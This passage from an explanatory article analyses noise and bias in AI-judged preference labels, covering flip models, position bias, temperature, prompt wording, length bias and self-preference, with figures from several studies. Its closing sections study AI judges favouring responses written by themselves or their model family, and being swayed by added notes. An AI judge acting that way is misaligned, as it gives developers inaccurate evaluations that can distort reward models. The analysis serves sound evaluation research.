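|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
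| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO, which assumes one flip rate for all pairs, fell below ordinary DPO when 40% of labels were reversed. FA-DPO stayed near 70%. This is good evidence that a flip model can recover from predictable errors when the errors follow a rule close to one the model can represent.

With real labels, however, the developer doesn't know which labels reflect raters' preferences and which were flipped. If raters choose the longer response 90% of the time, the formula fits equally well with a 90% preference for it and no flips, or with a 10% preference and every label flipped. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimates of the flip probabilities converge, but only if the preference model is already accurate. Training order also matters in practice. On a version of Anthropic's data with 20% of labels reversed, starting to train the flip model before the preference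 model raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

On unaltered UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO improved accuracy by about five points over ordinary DPO but left the win rate of the model's responses almost unchanged (66.9% against 67.0%). Xu and colleagues don't report the flip rate the method estimated for those labels, so the experiment doesn't provide a noise estimate for UltraFeedback.

### Do people confirm the flags?

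The obvious check is to have people relabel the pairs a model flags, but no published study appears to report what share of flagged preference pairs turn out to be real errors. Yeh and Li came closest by reading 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had passed. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Some of the labels were correct, but Yeh and Li don't say how many. They acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure how many errors a method misses or how many correct labels it flags.

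They also read HH-RLHF pairs on which the committee and a single AI judge, GPT-4o, disagreed. The two responses in these pairs were usually of similar quality, and sometimes both were harmful. The judge had to pick one, so it agreed with the original label about half the time, whereas the committee's votes were split. A flag on such a pair indicates an arbitrary choice rather than an error that a careful rater would correct.

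The human audit of the same dataset supports a similar conclusion. Yeh and colleagues examined why labels were unreliable in pairs where their own annotators had low agreement. They attributed 37% to different thresholds for what counts as good enough, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to mislabelling. These pairs were not flagged by a model, so the 2% does not measure how many flags are real errors. But a method that mostly flags hard-to-predict pairs may flag many pairs like these.

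Other checks use a model instead of people, or come from tasks other than preference labelling. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) had GPT-4 relabel HH-RLHF entries four times to find ambiguous ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the label errors confident learning identified in photographs and those people recognised. In the earlier study of natural language inference, fewer than half of the labels GPT-4 rated most suspicious were real errors.

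A developer can measure the true error rate by having experts check samples of both the pairs that the method flagged and the pairs that passed, since some of the passed pairs may also be mislabelled. Suppose the method flags 100 pairs in an invented dataset of 1,000, and experts would confirm 80% of the flags. If they also relabelled a random 200 of the 900 pairs that passed, they would find about 40 errors, and in all of them the rater had chosen the longer response. Weighting the two error rates by the size of each group gives a true error rate of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26%.

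## Swapping order and resampling in AI labels

An AI judge can label the same pair many times, in either order, without remembering its earlier answers. Developers can therefore use the crossed design described earlier for human raters, with the two orders replacing the two raters. Running the judge again in the same order measures random noise. Swapping the order is the usual test for position bias, but a swapped run is also a new run, so some of the verdicts that change would have changed without the swap.

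### Several runs in each order

Call the two responses A and B. Let a be the chance that the judge chooses A when A appears first, and b the chance that it chooses A when A appears second. A judge with no position bias has a = b. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b), depending on the order, so

average disagreement within an order = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

Two runs in opposite orders disagree if exactly one of them chooses A:

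disagreement between orders = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves a² − 2ab + b², so

disagreement between orders − average disagreement within an order = (a − b)²

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.6. Swapping the order changes 42% of verdicts. Rerunning the judge without a swap changes 18% of verdicts in one order and 48% in the other, an average of 33%. Random noise therefore accounts for 33 of the 42 percentage points, and position for the other 9.

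The calculation needs at least two runs in each order, or four calls per pair. Four calls give very little information about any single pair, but on 1,000 pairs like this one, the estimate of 9 points would have a standard error of about 1.2 points.

Across a dataset, the average of (a − b)² has two parts:

average of (a − b)² = (average of a − b)² + variance of (a − b)

The first part is a lean towards one position on all pairs, and the second comes from order effects that differ between pairs. A judge that favours the first position on half of the pairs and the second position on the rest may show no overall position bias, even though swapping changes many of its verdicts.

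One run in each order is enough to measure the judge's overall lean toward one position. The judge chooses the first position both times with probability a(1 − b) and the second position both times with probability b(1 − a). The difference is a − b. In the example, these probabilities are 36% and 6%, a difference of 30 points. Random noise adds equally to both, so a clear imbalance is evidence of position bias.

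### Repeatable verdicts that depend on position

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. They ran 16 of the judges three to five times on each item, in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first position. Without ties, this equals half the average difference between a and b. The table shows three judges' results on MT-Bench.

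| Judge | Retest reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges and the most position-biased of all 21. A judge can be both, because one that always chooses the first response (a = 1, b = 0) never changes its verdict when rerun. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend checking for position bias before treating a repeatable judge as reliable.

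The exact size of Qwen's position bias is less certain, because part of its 0.192 score could come from ties. If Qwen never called a tie, that score would mean that swapping the order reversed at least 38% of its verdicts. By the same arithmetic, swapping should have changed at least 11.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts, given its score of 0.057, but the reported figure is 7.7%. Ties could explain the mismatch. If ties count in the total, a judge that has no position bias and calls a tie on 10% of pairs would choose the first position 45% of the time and get a bias score of 0.05.

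Order matters more on harder items. JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks, has 350 items with objectively correct answers. The median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Average retest reliability was only slightly lower on JudgeBench (0.911) than on MT-Bench (0.943), so extra random noise probably explains less than half of the increase in changed verdicts.

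### The same judge on different tasks

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the BayesJudge model described earlier, had three judges compare pairs of news summaries, once in each order. The prompt asked for a single letter and allowed ties. The counts below are out of 1,000 pairs. "Other changes" are mostly pairs that the judge called a tie in only one order. The last column shows each judge's chance of choosing the first of two equally good summaries, leaving ties aside, based on BayesJudge's estimate of the judge's position bias.

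| Judge | First both times | Second both times | Other changes | Chance of choosing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 1% |

Random noise would produce similar numbers in the first two columns, so it can't explain the results for GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively free of position bias, but its counts lean towards the second position by 30 pairs (standard error about 10), so it may have a small bias.

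Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 79% of pairs. On the scale that Norman and colleagues used, this is a position bias of about 0.40, but they measured only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench. For GPT-4o-mini, the two figures are about 0.12 and 0.047. The tasks and prompts differed. Norman and colleagues recorded written reasoning with each verdict, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed only a letter, which may have increased the judges' reliance on position. Whatever the cause, a developer can't use a judge's position bias on one task to correct labels on another.

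BayesJudge separates preference from position using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. In the earlier example, the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, when A appears first and ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, when it appears second. The model assumes that position adds a fixed amount in one order and subtracts it in the other, so

preference = (2.20 + 0.41) / 2 = 1.30

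position = (2.20 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.90

A preference of 1.30 corresponds to a 79% chance of choosing A without the position effect. Averaging a and b gives 75%. The two methods always favour the same response when there are no ties. With the first order alone, the developer would have only the 2.20, which could come from a strong preference, a strong position bias or any mixture of the two.

### What temperature zero removes

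A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. If a judge gives its verdict as a single word and would choose A with probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it chooses A with probability

p^(1/T) / [ p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) ]

At a temperature of 0.5, a 60% chance becomes 69% and a 90% chance becomes 99%. As T approaches zero, the judge always gives the more probable verdict. The table shows the effect on two pairs with the same difference between a and b.

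| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| a and b at temperature 1 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.4 |
| Swapping changes the verdict | 42% | 54% |
| a and b at temperature 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Swapping changes the verdict | 0% | 100% |

In principle, temperature zero removes all disagreement between identical runs. Position bias remains on pairs where swapping the responses changes which verdict is more probable, and on those pairs the judge goes from favoring one position more often than not to favoring it every time. The same happens with any other bias: if a judge picks a worse but more confident response 70% of the time when sampling, it will pick that response every time at temperature zero.

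Models that run on a provider's servers can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, because of small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how much this affects a judge based on GPT-4.1. The judge compared fixed responses from two models to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. In each run, the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts decided the win, loss or tie.

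When Yorke reran the same setup, 21.2% of outcomes changed. The overall scores in the three runs were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other, so they nearly cancelled. If each change were equally likely to favour either model, the typical imbalance would be about ten changes. With each change worth half a win, that imbalance would move the score by one point, close to the 1.2-point difference between those runs.

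Position bias is unlikely to explain these changes, since every run included both orders. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Outcomes changed on 43% of the prompts that another run had scored as exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with the largest margins. Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, so outcomes would probably change less often in most comparisons.

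Asking for reasons may also make verdicts less repeatable. In setups that asked the judge to reason first, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in setups that asked for only the verdict. A longer text gives small rounding differences more chances to change a word, which can then change the rest of the reasoning. Yorke's experiment doesn't establish the cause, because the shorter instructions also left out other steps.

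### Random order within the repeats

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 questions, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini wrote one response in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. The flip rate (the share of runs that differed from the most common verdict) averaged 13.6%.

The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict, and it is lower than the chance that two runs disagree. If the flip rate is 25%, two runs disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, of the time. At the average flip rates Yagubyan reports for the easier and harder questions, two runs would disagree on 14% to 21% of questions, ignoring ties.

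Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so the flip rate can include position bias as well as random noise. Whether it does depends on the pair:

| a and b | Average flip rate with a fixed order | Flip rate with a random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 50% |

In the first row, the majority prefers A in both orders, so shuffling has no effect on the average flip rate. In the other two rows, swapping the order reverses the majority, so shuffling makes position bias look like noise. The 13.6% is therefore an upper estimate of the flip rate from noise alone. Reporting the flip rate separately for each order would remove the ambiguity.

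The same problem affects the runs at temperature zero. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in the provider's system. But if these runs were also shuffled, a perfectly repeatable judge could produce those flips by choosing according to position on a few questions. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts varied on seven of the 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. If the judge had chosen purely by position on all seven, ten shuffled runs of each question would give an average flip rate of about 9% across the 29 questions, close to the observed 7.9%.

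Yagubyan recommends taking a majority over repeated runs. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. The paper calls results that differ from the 50-run majority "incorrect", but it has no independent labels to check that majority against, and a biased judge would also reach a stable majority that was wrong.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

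A developer can replace the two orders in the crossed design with two versions of the instructions. The developer again subtracts the average disagreement within each version from the disagreement between versions. Yorke made this comparison for several changes to the GPT-4.1 judge's instructions. All figures except the score are percentages of prompts or percentage points.

| Instructions | Outcomes changed on a rerun | Outcomes different from the default | Difference beyond reruns | Change in overall score |
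|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.2 | – | – | – |
| Adds that the task is coding assistance | 17.7 | 23.3 | 3.8 | +0.47 |
| Puts accuracy first | 19.3 | 26.9 | 6.7 | −0.49 |
| Asks for the verdict only | 5.6 | 41.6 | 28.2 | −4.09 |

The accuracy instructions changed more outcomes than reruns did but left the overall score almost unchanged, so a developer who compared only overall scores would have missed the effect. The new outcomes may be better, since the instructions asked for a different order of priorities.

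Asking for only the verdict made the judge much more repeatable but produced different labels. Most of the difference came from ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. Yorke's scoring also records a tie when the judge favours the first position equally strongly in both orders, because the two verdicts cancel. Shorter instructions could therefore have produced more ties by making the judge rely more on position. Comparing the verdicts in each order would show whether this happened.

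Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to change only the wording of the judges' instructions. They wrote four paraphrases of each judge's instructions and tested five language models on 12 datasets, with the temperature close to zero. The judges rated single responses instead of choosing between two. Agreement was high across five identical runs (kappa 0.89), but across the five wordings it averaged 0.40 in their results table, although their text gives 0.24. Agreement across wordings was higher when the judge checked an answer against supplied evidence (0.69) than when it rated the general quality of a dialogue (0.26).

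Ten human annotators who saw the same paraphrases had a kappa of 0.80. Subasic and colleagues conclude that rewording affects AI judges more than people. The size of the gap is uncertain because they normalised the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1, whereas kappa can be negative.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task. In one example, the criterion for a response changed from "understandable" to "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation could meet the first criterion and fail the second. Human annotators saw the paired instructions as similar but not identical, giving them an average score of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task.

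Yagubyan's smaller test compared two sets of instructions on ten questions, with 20 runs per judge for each set. The majority verdict differed between the sets in five of 20 cases. Random noise alone would probably have changed about one verdict, since a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time. One set also included step-by-step instructions, so the wording wasn't the only difference.

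These effects are systematic for a developer who knows which instructions the judge received. A developer normally uses one version of the instructions for a whole dataset, so rerunning the judge or swapping the order won't reveal these effects.

### Length correlations close to zero

Norman and colleagues also measured length bias on MT-Bench as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two responses. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern, but caution that they tested only one set of instructions.

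These correlations are too low to be reassuring. If the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, a perfect judge will choose it 60% of the time. Treating length as just "longer" or "shorter", this gives a correlation of about 0.20, while a correlation of 0.01 means that the longer response wins about 50.5% of the time. We would expect this from an unbiased judge only if length had almost nothing to do with quality on MT-Bench. Otherwise, the judges would need a bias towards shorter responses that happened to cancel the advantage of the longer ones.

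The results are also unusually uniform. With 2,391 pairs, a judge whose true correlation is zero would typically have a measured correlation about 0.02 above or below zero by chance. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so their results aren't independent, but 21 different judges would still normally vary more than this.

An error in the calculation could produce the same pattern. Suppose the analysis combined both orders and recorded verdicts as "first" or "second", but didn't reverse the length difference when it swapped the responses. A judge that always chose the longer response would choose the first response in one order and the second in the other, but the recorded length difference would be the same both times. The two verdicts would cancel, and the correlation would be zero. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual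 verdicts, which would let others check the calculation.

The gold-item test for length bias described earlier would be more informative. Swapping the order can't replace it, because a response stays the same length wherever it appears.

### Biases that pass both tests

A judge can be wrong in the same way in every run and in both orders. For example, it may tend to choose responses that it or a related model wrote, which is called self-preference. The table compares four invented judges on a pair in which the judge wrote response A, but response B is better.

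| Judge | Disagreement within an order | Disagreement between orders | A's share of verdicts, averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always chooses the first position | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always chooses its own response | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always chooses the better response | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tests identify the first two judges but can't distinguish the last two without a gold label. Averaging over both orders cancels a position effect, which helps each response once, but not self-preference, which helps the same response both times.

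Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found repeatable errors of this kind in scores for single responses. Two small judges scored 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly (0.28 and 0.34) with the average scores of nine human annotators, who agreed closely with one another. The judges' scores were also too high, by 23 and 10 points on average. If a judge scored both responses too high by the same amount, the error would cancel in a preference label, but the weak correlations suggest that the judges would often rank responses differently from people.

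As with confident learning, cleaning the labels can strengthen a bias that survives it. A developer may run the judge on each pair once in each order and keep only the pairs on which the verdicts agree. Suppose a judge chooses its own response 80% of the time in either order, although the two responses are equally good. Among the pairs that remain, the judge chooses its own response 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, of the time.

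Self-preference is also more harmful than position bias when the labels train a reward model. If the developer shuffles the order and the reward model scores each response separately, position bias acts much like random label flips, and the reward model can't learn it. But the reward model can learn to give higher scores to any response with features of the judge's own writing, such as its usual phrasing or layout.

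Recent measurements of self-preference are less direct than those of position bias. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how judges of computer code respond to notes added to pairs of solutions when the code itself is unchanged. One note attributed a solution to the judge's own model family, and others described a solution as refined or as following expert advice. Several kinds of note moved verdicts towards the solution they favoured, which raised accuracy when that solution was correct and lowered it when it was wrong. The largest change for a GPT-based judge came from a note about attractive formatting and trivia, which reduced accuracy on pairs of software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

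The note about the judge's own model family tests whether a judge favours a response with that label, not whether it recognises and favours its own writing. A label within a response, such as a sentence naming the model that wrote it, moves with the response when the order changes, so swapping would not remove any bias the label causes.

Yagubyan's data may contain a more direct measurement. The paper reports a position bias for GPT-4o-mini because "A" won the majority on 21 of 29 questions (72%), but it uses "A" both for the response shown first and for the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The second meaning fits the results better. If "A" meant the response shown first, a judge that reliably preferred one response would choose "A" in about half of the runs, because the order was shuffled. The flip rate would then be near 50%, but the median was only 4%.

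If "A" means the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote, GPT-4o-mini preferred its own response to GPT-4o's on 21 of 29 questions (72%). GPT-4.1-mini, judging the same responses, preferred GPT-4o-mini's on 17 (59%). The difference is only four questions, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1-mini also comes from the same company and may share some of GPT-4o-mini's preferences.

As with length, counting verdicts can't separate bias from a real difference in quality, so measuring self-preference properly requires gold labels for pairs in which the judge wrote one of the responses. Comparing the judge with judges from other companies is cheaper, but it will underestimate the bias if those judges share its preferences, as the correlated errors described earlier suggest they might.
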